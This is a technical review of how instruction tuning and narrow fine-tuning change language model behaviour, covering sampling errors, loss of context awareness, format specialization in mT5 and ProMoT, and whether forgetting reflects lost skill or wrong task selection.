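Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in opinion surveys. They describe a person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer and repeat this many times. This works only if the model's answers vary as real people's do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the simplest form of this ability by asking models to pick an option at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent.

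They measured the error with the total variation distance between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the observed frequencies $q_i$ over 200 calls:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers A on the 70/30 task scores 0.30. The table gives results for the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The bottom row also includes a fair coin and an even choice among five options.

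| Target, in percent | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean of five targets | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned version had the larger average error in every family. Tuned Qwen's scores on all five targets matched, to two decimals, those of a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. But all three base models also failed on both of the uneven five-option targets, with errors above the researchers' threshold of 0.20. And tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 task from 0.15 to 0.02.

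Jang and colleagues examined which part of the training matters, using OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage. The average error rose with each stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on responses, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the training of the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens without an instruction focus, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's, so more training alone didn't cause the increase.

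They also treated the tuning as a quantity that can be turned up or down. Subtracting the base weights from the tuned weights gives the tuning update, $\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$. The researchers then tested models with the weights

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\tau$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.25, keeping the prompt the same throughout. For OLMo-2 after its first tuning stage, the error was 0.236 with none of the update, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with a quarter more than the developers had applied. For Qwen2.5 the corresponding figures were 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519. Because only the weights changed, a difference in prompt format can't explain the rise. The experiment still treats the update as one block, so it doesn't identify which training examples produced the effect.

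It's less clear whether these models are unable to do the task or are doing a different one. When GPT-4o was asked to describe the target distribution instead of drawing from it, it was off by only 0.03 on average, but this test was easy because the targets were stated. In a harder test with 100 real survey questions, the model's direct estimates of how the public had answered were off by 0.22, while its pooled answers in the role of 100 different people were off by 0.46. So it had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect.

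The model seems to give its single preferred answer when the prompt asks for a random draw. Unlike the extra code, this behavior persisted under every prompt tried. Eight prompts asked for one draw at a time, and some of them named the bias or gave the model a sampling procedure to follow, but the average error was at least 0.43 with each.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem either. On some targets, the model's raw score for the favored option exceeded the next option's by 14 or more. Turning a gap of 14 into odds of 70 to 30 requires a temperature $T$ that satisfies $e^{14/T}=7/3$, or about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. So the tuned model in practice cannot do the task when it calls for independent random draws, even though it can describe what the result should look like.

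### Losing track of the text in the prompt

A model that answers "Paris" instead of translating the question has used what it learned in training but ignored the prompt's instruction. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a related weakness in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They define context awareness as the ability to find and understand information the user supplies and respond accordingly.

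In the main test, the researchers hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. The sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The score is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the output, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position. The test requires little skill in following instructions, so it also suits base models. To make it even fairer to them, the researchers wrote the start of the response and had the model continue it.

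The comparison covered eight pairs of open models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each tuned model was run with and without its chat template, the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. With the template, six of the eight tuned models did worse than their base versions. All eight did better without the template than with it. In the clearest case, the base model scored 100 percent, while the tuned model scored 99.3 percent without the template and 84.7 percent with it. The tuned model's score with the template fell to 72 percent when it had to start the response itself. Elsewhere the differences were often only a few points, and one tuned model beat its base version with or without the template, scoring 95.6 percent with it against 86.9 percent for the base.

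These models could still find the sentence, since removing a few markers can't restore a lost ability. The chat format made them less likely to use the sentence, but the test doesn't establish what they did instead.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. In one middle layer, the researchers took the head that attended most to the user's text and measured its weights just before the model produced the first word of its answer. When they added the chat template, the share of attention on the user's tokens fell in every model, and the share on the assistant's tokens rose. They excluded the template's markers from this calculation, so the shift isn't just attention moving to the markers.

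The shift doesn't always cause a failure. It also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on texts short enough for these models to find the sentence every time. To test whether it contributes, the researchers changed the attention weights directly:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Att}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\begin{cases}\mathrm{Att}(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is a user token}\\ \alpha\,\mathrm{Att}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

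Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1 again, so the user's text gets a larger share. Wang and colleagues applied this to one head in each layer of two Llama 2 chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 92.1 to 93.8 percent, against 95.8 percent without the template. This closed a little under half the gap, using the best of six values of $\alpha$, which they had picked on the same test. The effects on reading comprehension were tiny, and both models got slightly worse on DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts from a passage. The shift in attention thus probably explains part of the problem, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all of it.

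#### Marking the examples that need the text

The researchers trace the bias to the tuning data. If a model already knows the answer to a training question, it can produce the right response without consulting any text that comes with the question. Many such examples could teach it that the user's text matters little. They therefore scored every response $Y_m$ in a conversation by how much the model attends to the user's messages $X_1,\dots,X_m$ while producing it:

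$$s(Y_m)=\frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y\in Y_m}\max_{h}\sum_{x\in X_1\cup\dots\cup X_m}\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$$

For each token of the response, the formula adds up each head $h$'s attention on the user tokens and takes the highest total. It then averages these totals over the response. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10 percent of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, counted as dependent on the user's text. The figures were 18 percent for UltraChat and 23 percent for WizardLM, two other popular datasets.

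The remedy is to add a special token to those instructions before tuning. The model can then learn to associate the token with close attention to the text, and users can add it to the prompt when they need this behavior. The table compares ordinary tuning with this method for two base models. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and MT-Bench tests general chat quality, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. Every test of the models tuned with the special token included it.

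| Tuning data | Base model | Hidden sentence, % | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Llama 2 7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama 3 8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | Llama 2 7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| UltraChat | Llama 3 8B | 100 → 100 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM | Llama 2 7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
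| WizardLM | Llama 3 8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

The method helped a great deal when ordinary tuning had left the model poor at finding the sentence. Gains on SQuAD were small but appeared in every row. Chat quality fell in three of the six cases, including both that used ShareGPT, which had the smallest share of marked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model also associates the token with other features of the marked examples, such as their style, and that this problem is worse when the marked set is small and very different from the rest of the data. The method also requires someone to decide for each prompt whether to add the token.

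### The trade-off in the other direction

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found a similar loss and then reversed the order of training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, to answer questions from supplied passages and to summarize articles, and then tuned it on general instructions. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness, meaning how far the supplied text supports what the model writes, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and full-sentence answers.

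The tuned model wrote longer responses, which leave more room for unsupported claims, but faithfulness also dropped substantially among responses no longer than the reference answer. The overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. So the model still answered and summarized, but it often ignored the prompt's instruction not to add new information.

The loss was probably larger because the researchers had removed from the instruction data the examples that came with a text to work on, to keep the two kinds of training separate. InstructGPT's training included summaries and questions about supplied texts, and it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on such tasks. So instruction tuning doesn't have to make a model less faithful if enough of the instructions involve a text.

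To test the reverse order, Wu and colleagues took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on ShareGPT conversations, and trained it further on the passages and articles. The table shows its scores before and after this training, along with scores for two ways of combining the goals.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, extracted answers | Following instructions |
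|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of both kinds | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then 8,000 selected outputs | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then 2,000 selected outputs | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on the supplied texts alone cut the score for following instructions by 38 percent. Shorter answers caused some of this drop. On a separate sample of prompts, the score fell by 36.8 percent overall, but by 22 percent among responses whose length had hardly changed. A rating from GPT-4 can't show whether the model had become less capable or had carried over habits from the reading tasks. The 0.10 in the first row should also be interpreted cautiously, because an extracted answer counts as faithful only if its exact wording appears in the passages, and a correct answer in a full sentence usually fails that test.

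Mixing the two kinds of data recovered most of what the model had lost. The last two rows add a step called RESET, in which the mixed model writes several responses to each training prompt, automatic judges score them, and the model trains on the best ones. The smaller training set, chosen from more candidates, gave results about as good or better with a quarter of the examples. Similar automatic measures selected the training outputs and graded the final model, so part of the gain may come from fitting the judges. The improvement also extended to datasets not used in training, such as WikiSum, a summarization test on which faithfulness rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

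## How training on one task makes a model give every answer in one format

When the training responses are all alike, it is easier to tell whether a model has carried over a habit from training or lost an ability. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a task that allowed only two responses, "True" and "False", and then counted how often it gave those responses to prompts about something else.

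The team trained mT5 XXL, a multilingual base model from Google with 13 billion parameters, on a single task. The task came from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a set of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first. Every prompt had the same layout and ended with a question about whether the second sentence was true or false. The team chose mT5, which had no instruction tuning, over FLAN-T5 because FLAN-T5's training had already included the datasets they needed for testing.

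### "True" as an answer to trivia

During the training, Wang and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90 percent of the outputs were "True" or "False". They also asked for translations from English into German, again with one example, and after 500 steps, more than 99 percent of those outputs were "True" or "False". The base model had answered some of the trivia questions correctly with the same kind of prompt, but the worked example now had almost no effect.

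In 300 steps of 64 examples each, the model trained on 19,200 examples. RTE has only 2,490, so the model trained on each sentence pair about eight times. This repetition probably isn't the main cause. SNLI is a much larger dataset of the same kind, with three permitted responses. After at most 1,000 steps on SNLI, the model scored zero on two translation tests and two summarization tests, and its TriviaQA score fell from 17.6 to 4.5 percent.

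Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. They use "format" to mean the features that the training examples share but text in general does not, such as their language, length, punctuation and use of capitals. Jin and colleagues consider it a form of forgetting that often starts early and may leave the model's deeper knowledge intact.

A comparison of two training tasks supports the idea that the format is the problem. The test sets CB and WiC both use the labels "True" and "False", and CB also uses "Neither". With one example in the prompt, the base model scored 46 percent on CB and 50 percent on WiC. After training on RTE, which uses the same labels, it scored 73 percent on CB and 50 percent on WiC. After training on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test whose answers are the letters A to D, it scored zero on both. Random guessing among the permitted labels would score well above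 zero, so the model must have almost stopped using them.

### What the first training steps change

Wang and colleagues looked at the gradients to find out when the model learns the format. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the gradient on a batch of examples indicates what the model is about to learn from them.

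The team made a second version of RTE in which they shuffled the labels at random among the sentence pairs. All the responses were still "True" or "False", but they no longer had anything to do with the sentences. A model can learn the format from this version, along with how common each label is, but nothing about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then took the same batch of sentence pairs twice. They computed the full gradient $g$ with the real labels and the format-only gradient $g_{\text{format}}$ with the shuffled ones, and compared their directions:

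$$\cos(g,g_{\text{format}})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Before any training, the cosine was close to 1, so the first update would have been almost the same with random labels as with correct ones. The team then trained the model on the real RTE data and repeated the comparison at later steps. The cosine dropped sharply after about 300 steps and was around 0.2 at step 400. By then, nearly all of the model's outputs on TriviaQA were "True" or "False".

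Splitting the loss into two parts explains this result. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ its label, and $F$ the event that the response is one of the two labels. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=-\log p_\theta(F\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,F)$$

The first term on the right is large when the model rarely uses either label, and the second is large when it chooses the wrong one. Shuffling the labels affects only the second term. At the start of training, the first term pushes the model toward the two labels on every example in the batch. The second pushes it toward "True" on some examples and "False" on others, so its effects largely cancel out in the batch average. Once the model reliably uses one of the labels, the first term and its gradient are close to zero. The remaining gradient comes from the second term, which differs between the real and shuffled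 data.

This is good evidence that the model learned the format before it learned much about entailment. But the 0.2 doesn't measure how much it knew about entailment at step 400. By then, the shuffled labels also push the model away from correct answers, so the "format-only" gradient no longer isolates the format. The published measurements also come from one layer of one model on one task.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of events in models trained on an artificial grammar (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*). When they fine-tuned the models on only some of the grammar's rules, the models soon stopped producing text that used the other rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted far longer.

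### Moving the format into a removable prompt

If the model learns the format first, it might be possible to store the format somewhere other than the model's weights. Wang and colleagues built a method on this idea, called ProMoT (Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning). A language model converts each token of a prompt to a vector before processing it. The researchers placed 100 extra vectors, known as a soft prompt, in front of the converted prompt. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words.

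ProMoT first froze the model's weights and trained only a soft prompt on the task, for 5,000 steps. It then froze the soft prompt, kept it in front of every training example, and trained the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps. After training, it kept the soft prompt for prompts in the training format and dropped it for all others.

The soft prompt should bring $p_\theta(F\mid x)$ close to 1 before the second stage begins, so the first term of the split loss is then near zero and the weights change mainly to improve the choice between labels. But the soft prompt can learn more than the format, and on RTE it learned much more. With the model frozen, the soft prompt alone reached 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.1 percent for standard fine-tuning and 92.8 percent for ProMoT. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so each score is about two examples below the next highest. The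 second stage had very little left to teach the model, which may be part of why it did so little damage.

English-to-French translation is a better test because more of the skill had to go into the model's weights. On this task, the soft prompt alone scored 39.3 BLEU, standard fine-tuning scored 41.8, and ProMoT scored 41.3.

### Results on eight other tasks

The table shows scores on eight tests not used in training, with four worked examples in each prompt and no soft prompt. The scores are accuracy for CB and WiC, exact match for the two question-answering tests, BLEU for translation, and ROUGE-2 for the summarization tests, XSum and WikiLingua. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences the output shares with a reference summary.

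| Test | Base mT5 | RTE, standard | RTE, ProMoT | French, standard | French, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| WiC | 49.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Web Questions | 13.0 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
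| XSum | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| WikiLingua | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 11.7 | 20.6 |

The means are misleading. Standard training on RTE reduced six of the eight scores to practically zero, but the mean fell by only about 2 points because the score on CB rose by 30. CB has just 56 test examples, and its task is almost the same as RTE. CB also accounts for most of ProMoT's rise in the mean after training on RTE. WiC adds little information because every model in the table scored close to 50, about what guessing between its two possible answers would give.

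The question-answering scores are more convincing. The model kept almost all of its TriviaQA score when it was trained on RTE with ProMoT, and lost all of it under standard training. Its summarization scores rose above the base model's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better grounding in the source text. In their example, the base model wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix when the article was about the Italian one, and the ProMoT model named the right race. But the base model was unusually bad at summarizing when given four examples. With one example, it scored 6.4 on XSum and 4.6 on WikiLingua, and ProMoT raised these scores only to 7.0 and 4.8.

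After training on French, the model could fail in a less obvious way than by answering "True". In one published output, the prompt asked for a German translation and included an example, but the model translated the sentence into French, the output language from its training. When asked for a summary in English, it wrote in French, and when asked about Harley-Davidson's headquarters, it repeated the question and then began looping. These outputs were hand-picked, but they are consistent with the near-zero German and Romanian scores.

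With ProMoT, the same French data raised the German score from 8.8 to 15.6 and the Romanian score from 3.9 to 17.8. Training on French evidently taught the model something useful for translating into other languages, and under standard training the model's tendency to answer in French may have hidden this benefit. Checking whether the standard model still had the skill would require examining its internals, such as function vectors, which are activation patterns that represent a task. Even with ProMoT, the model trained on French did worse than the base model at answering questions and summarizing.

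#### Controls and the comparison with LoRA

Wang and colleagues tried three simpler alternatives to ProMoT on RTE. The first trained the soft prompt and the model together in one stage, the second attached a fixed soft prompt of random vectors, and the third put an ordinary worked example before every training input. With one example in the test prompt, none of these models scored above 1 percent on TriviaQA, while a version of ProMoT whose training prompts also included an example scored 17.8 percent.

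Extra parameters don't help by themselves, and neither does a marker that appears on every training prompt. No training example lacked the marker, so the loss never penalized the model for answering "True" without it. The ordinary worked example was equally uninformative in training because the correct response was always "True" or "False".

They also tested ProMoT with LoRA in place of the soft prompt in its first stage. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. This test doesn't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes with LoRA alone. After training on French, with one example in the test prompt, the TriviaQA score was 13.6 with the soft prompt, about 5 with LoRA, and almost zero with standard fine-tuning. On English to German, the soft prompt scored 15.5 BLEU and the better of two LoRA settings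 scored 1.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt works better because it resembles the descriptions of format in ordinary text, but they didn't test this.

#### A weaker effect in PaLM

The effect also appeared in other models, though not always as strongly. T5 XXL, which is similar to mT5 but trained mostly on English, dropped from 34.2 percent on TriviaQA to almost zero after standard training on RTE. It scored 33.9 percent when trained with ProMoT instead.

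PaLM 8B kept more of its performance on other tasks than mT5 did. It is a Google model with the same basic design as most chat models, whereas the T5 models are encoder-decoder networks. After standard training on French, PaLM still scored 37.1 percent on TriviaQA, down from 44.7, but its scores for translating into German and Romanian fell from 23.9 to 3.8 BLEU and from 19.9 to 4.0. With ProMoT, the translation scores fell less, to 19.3 and 13.2, but did not improve on the originals. So training on one task does not inevitably make a model use that task's format for every answer, as happened with mT5. PaLM's performance suffered most on prompts that differed from the training prompts only in the name of the target language.

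### Format first, then skill

In *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023) found the same order under conditions closer to ordinary instruction tuning. They considered a company that wants a general assistant that is also good at one of the company's own tasks. They trained four 7-billion-parameter base models (LLaMA, Falcon, Bloom and Pythia) on a broad set of instructions with responses from GPT-4, and added between 0 and 1,000 examples of one task. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and finding the names of people and places in a text.

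To separate format from skill, they measured both exact match and correctness. Exact match requires the output to be identical to the reference, so "The sentence is positive" counts as wrong when the reference is "positive". Human graders and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was right, regardless of format. As the number of task examples increased, exact match jumped first, while the quality of the answers stayed the same or dipped slightly. The answers started to improve only after the models had mastered the format, which generally took a few hundred examples.

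Faysse and colleagues also trained models on examples written by GPT-4, some of which they gave random labels. The models could still learn the format. This agrees with the gradient experiment: random labels are enough to teach a model what its answers should look like, though not which answer is right. A company can therefore use cheap synthetic examples to teach the format and save human-written ones for the skill. The team found that models made much better use of the human data when they were trained on 100 synthetic examples first.

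Their results also show that word-overlap scores can mislead. On three classification tasks, adding 1,000 task examples raised a measure of word overlap with the reference answers by 514 percent, while the human graders' scores rose by 12 percent. Most of the apparent improvement came from the format. Such a measure can also exaggerate a loss when a model answers correctly in an unexpected form, although this can't explain why mT5 answered "True" to trivia questions.

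#### Early and late in pretraining

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, asked whether the amount of pretraining affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. They used copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, that its developers had published from many points during pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies on one task at a time, using 6,000 examples of summarization, question writing, inference or paraphrase detection. They tested each tuned copy with three prompt layouts: the one used in training, a plainly worded instruction, and the input with only four worked examples to indicate the task.

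The performance of copies from early in pretraining depended heavily on whether the test prompt had the training layout. Later copies did about equally well with the training layout and with a written instruction. So did Llama 3 8B, though Sun and Dredze tested only the finished model. All the models did worst when given only the input. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how to lay out its response, while further pretraining makes it better at using instructions. This suggests that a model with more pretraining depends less on the exact wording used in fine-tuning. But the test changed only how the prompt presented the task, so it can't show whether the model would switch to a different task when asked.

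A second experiment tested models on a different type of task from the one they were tuned on. After tuning on classification, OLMo's scores on generation tasks, such as writing summaries, fell by an average of 61.4 percent, and Llama 3's fell by 61.0 percent. Tuning on generation left OLMo's classification scores almost unchanged. The large drop fits format specialization, because a model that has learned to reply with a label would do badly at summaries. However, Sun and Dredze did not report how many of the outputs were labels.

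The lack of harm in the other direction is weaker evidence. For classification, Sun and Dredze took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than the text the model wrote. A model that would have written a summary therefore still received credit if the right label had the highest probability. They also note that the base model performed at chance on these tasks, so its score had little room to fall.

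### Whether variety in the data prevents it

Most of these experiments train a model on a single task, whereas instruction tuning normally covers many. Wang and colleagues also used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Their results therefore show the effects uniform training data can have, but don't imply that a chat model tuned on varied instructions will answer everything with one word. To test whether variety helps, the team trained mT5 on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation. The table compares the results with those for each task alone, again with four examples in the prompt.

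| Test | Base mT5 | RTE only | French only | Both, standard | Both, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| Web Questions | 13.0 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18.8 |
| XSum | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| WikiLingua | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Training on two tasks restored most of the model's ability to answer questions, even though neither task involved trivia. Scores for translation into German and Romanian stayed near zero, as did those for summarization. A plausible explanation for the recovery is that the model must use the prompt to choose between a label and a French sentence, so it can no longer give the same kind of output every time. But every translation example in the mixture was into French, so nothing in the data taught the model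 to pay attention to the name of the target language.

Worked examples in the training prompts also helped once the data contained more than one task, though they hadn't helped at all when the model trained only on RTE. Adding them to the mixture raised the score for translating into Romanian from 1.5 to 5.6 BLEU and the score on WikiLingua from 0.7 to 4.3, when the test prompt contained one example. Training on prompts with examples can teach a model to use them only if the right kind of response varies from prompt to prompt.

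Models tuned on a much broader mixture of tasks do better. FLAN, which Wei and colleagues tuned on dozens of datasets with written instructions, improved on most kinds of task that its training had left out. Faysse and colleagues found little forgetting when they added 1,000 examples of one task to their broad instruction set, about 2 percent of the data. They reported a drop of less than 1 percent on general instructions, which is right for the average of the four models, although Bloom and Falcon each lost about 2 points on a 100-point scale while LLaMA gained 2. A narrow format thus does much less harm when it is a small part of varied training data.

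A broad dataset can still be uniform in some respects, and the gradient argument applies to any feature that nearly all the responses share. If most of them are short replies to factual questions, the model may learn to keep every response short. A habit of answering every question could arise in the same way, which would connect format specialization with the "Paris" failure. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

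#### Varying the instruction itself

Variety in the instructions matters as well as the number of tasks. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, kept the task the same and varied the instructions. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". They tested the models with prompts that used the numbers 1 to 4 for the four directions. Success on these prompts rose briefly during training and then collapsed to near zero, because the models increasingly wrote the old words.

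To check that the models could still solve the puzzles, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test. They told the models to answer in numbers but accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well on this test as on the original puzzles, so they were finding good moves and giving them in the words they had practised. The result was similar for Llama on a card game in which the prompt changed the value of the face cards, but Qwen sometimes used the new values.

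To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with randomly chosen words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt, so the model had to read the explanation to produce the right response. They report that the model did much better with unseen names, lost almost nothing on the original puzzles, and collapsed on the fake test, as one would expect if the old habit had gone. They tried this on only two puzzle-like tasks, but it shows that a model can learn to follow a changing instruction from data on a single task, provided that the instruction determines the response.

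The layout of the training prompts can also limit how far a habit spreads. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained base models first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second round of training made the models worse at following instructions on MMLU when both datasets used the same labels for question and answer, but using different labels for the mathematics problems largely prevented this. In models that were already instruction-tuned, training in the layout each model followed most reliably generally did more harm than training in another layout.

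Similarity between prompts also matters for classifiers. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that a model trained to answer one question about a kind of text can keep answering that question when the prompt asks a different one. They also found that later training on general instructions largely corrects this.

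## Whether the skill is lost or the wrong task is selected

After training on RTE, mT5 responded "True" or "False" to trivia questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. One explanation is that the training erased the knowledge needed to answer them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the strongest form of this view, that updates for a new task overwrite the weights that encoded the old one, and only retraining can restore the knowledge. The other explanation is that the knowledge remains, but the training changed which task the model selects for a given prompt.

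The guide backs its claim with a formula, in which $L_A$ is the loss on the old task, $L_B$ the loss on the new one and $\eta$ the step size:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L_B(\theta_t)\;\Rightarrow\;L_A(\theta_{t+1})\gg L_A(\theta_t)$$

But the formula describes only a rise in the old task's loss, which nobody disputes and which doing the wrong task would also cause.

### Separating the choice of task from the skill

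Suppose that a prompt $x$ could call for any of several tasks $t$. The probability that the model outputs $y$ is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $P(t\mid x)$ is the weight the model puts on task $t$, and $P(y\mid x,t)$ is the probability of output $y$ if the model does that task. When $y$ is correct, $P(y\mid x,t)$ measures the model's skill at the task. Erasing the skill lowers this probability, while changing which task the model selects changes $P(t\mid x)$.

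Suppose a model receives "Translate into German: What is the capital of France?" and gives "translate" a weight of 0.9 and "answer" a weight of 0.1. When it translates, it gets the sentence right 80 percent of the time. Tuning then multiplies the weight of "answer" by 20, which raises it to $2/(2+0.9)=0.69$ after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Adding one in-context example multiplies the weight of "translate" by 30, which lowers the weight of "answer" to $2/(2+27)=0.07$.

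| Invented example | Weight of "translate" | Weight of "answer" | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| After tuning | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| After tuning, one example | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

The model's skill at translating is 0.8 in every row. Losing that skill could produce the same drop. If the weights stayed at 0.9 and 0.1 but the skill fell from 0.8 to 0.28, the share of correct translations would also be 0.25. The example would then hardly help, since even a model that always chose to translate would succeed only 28 percent of the time. The wrong outputs would also be mostly bad translations, whereas a model that selects the wrong task mostly produces answers.

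The formula can describe both explanations, and both can be true of a model at once, so the formula is not evidence for either. Researchers can also write such a sum for a model that contains nothing resembling $t$. They can test the selection account only if they find something inside the model that works like a choice of task.

### Finding a task inside the model

The best candidate is the function vector. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to extract one, following a method that Todd and colleagues published in 2023.

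The procedure starts with prompts that contain several worked examples of one task $T$, such as words paired with their opposites. The researchers record the output of every attention head at the last token of each prompt and average it over the prompts, which gives $\bar h^T_{lk}$ for head $k$ in layer $l$. Next they shuffle the answers among the examples. The shuffled prompt $\hat p$ no longer shows what the task is, so the model usually gets the new input $x$ wrong. They then replace the output of a single head with its saved average and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

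$$\mathrm{CE}_{lk}=P\left(y\mid[\hat p,x],\;h_{lk}\to\bar h^T_{lk}\right)-P\left(y\mid[\hat p,x]\right)$$

A head with a large effect carries information about the task that the shuffled examples lack. The function vector $\theta_T$ is the sum of the saved averages of the ten heads with the largest effects.

To test the vector, researchers give the model an input without examples and add $\theta_T$ to its activations at one layer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, and called $\theta_T$ an instruction vector. Adding the vector raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 24 to 68 percent. Subtracting it in a setting where the model had been doing well cut accuracy from 52 percent to zero. Random vectors had a negligible effect. Adding the vector also helped on a task in which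 the model has to pick the last word in a list and translate it into Spanish.

The vector only triggers the task, and the model still has to supply the Spanish words. This makes it useful for telling whether the model has lost the skill or selected the wrong task, because the vector can raise the weight of a task without teaching the model how to do it.

### Knowledge that survives a failed instruction

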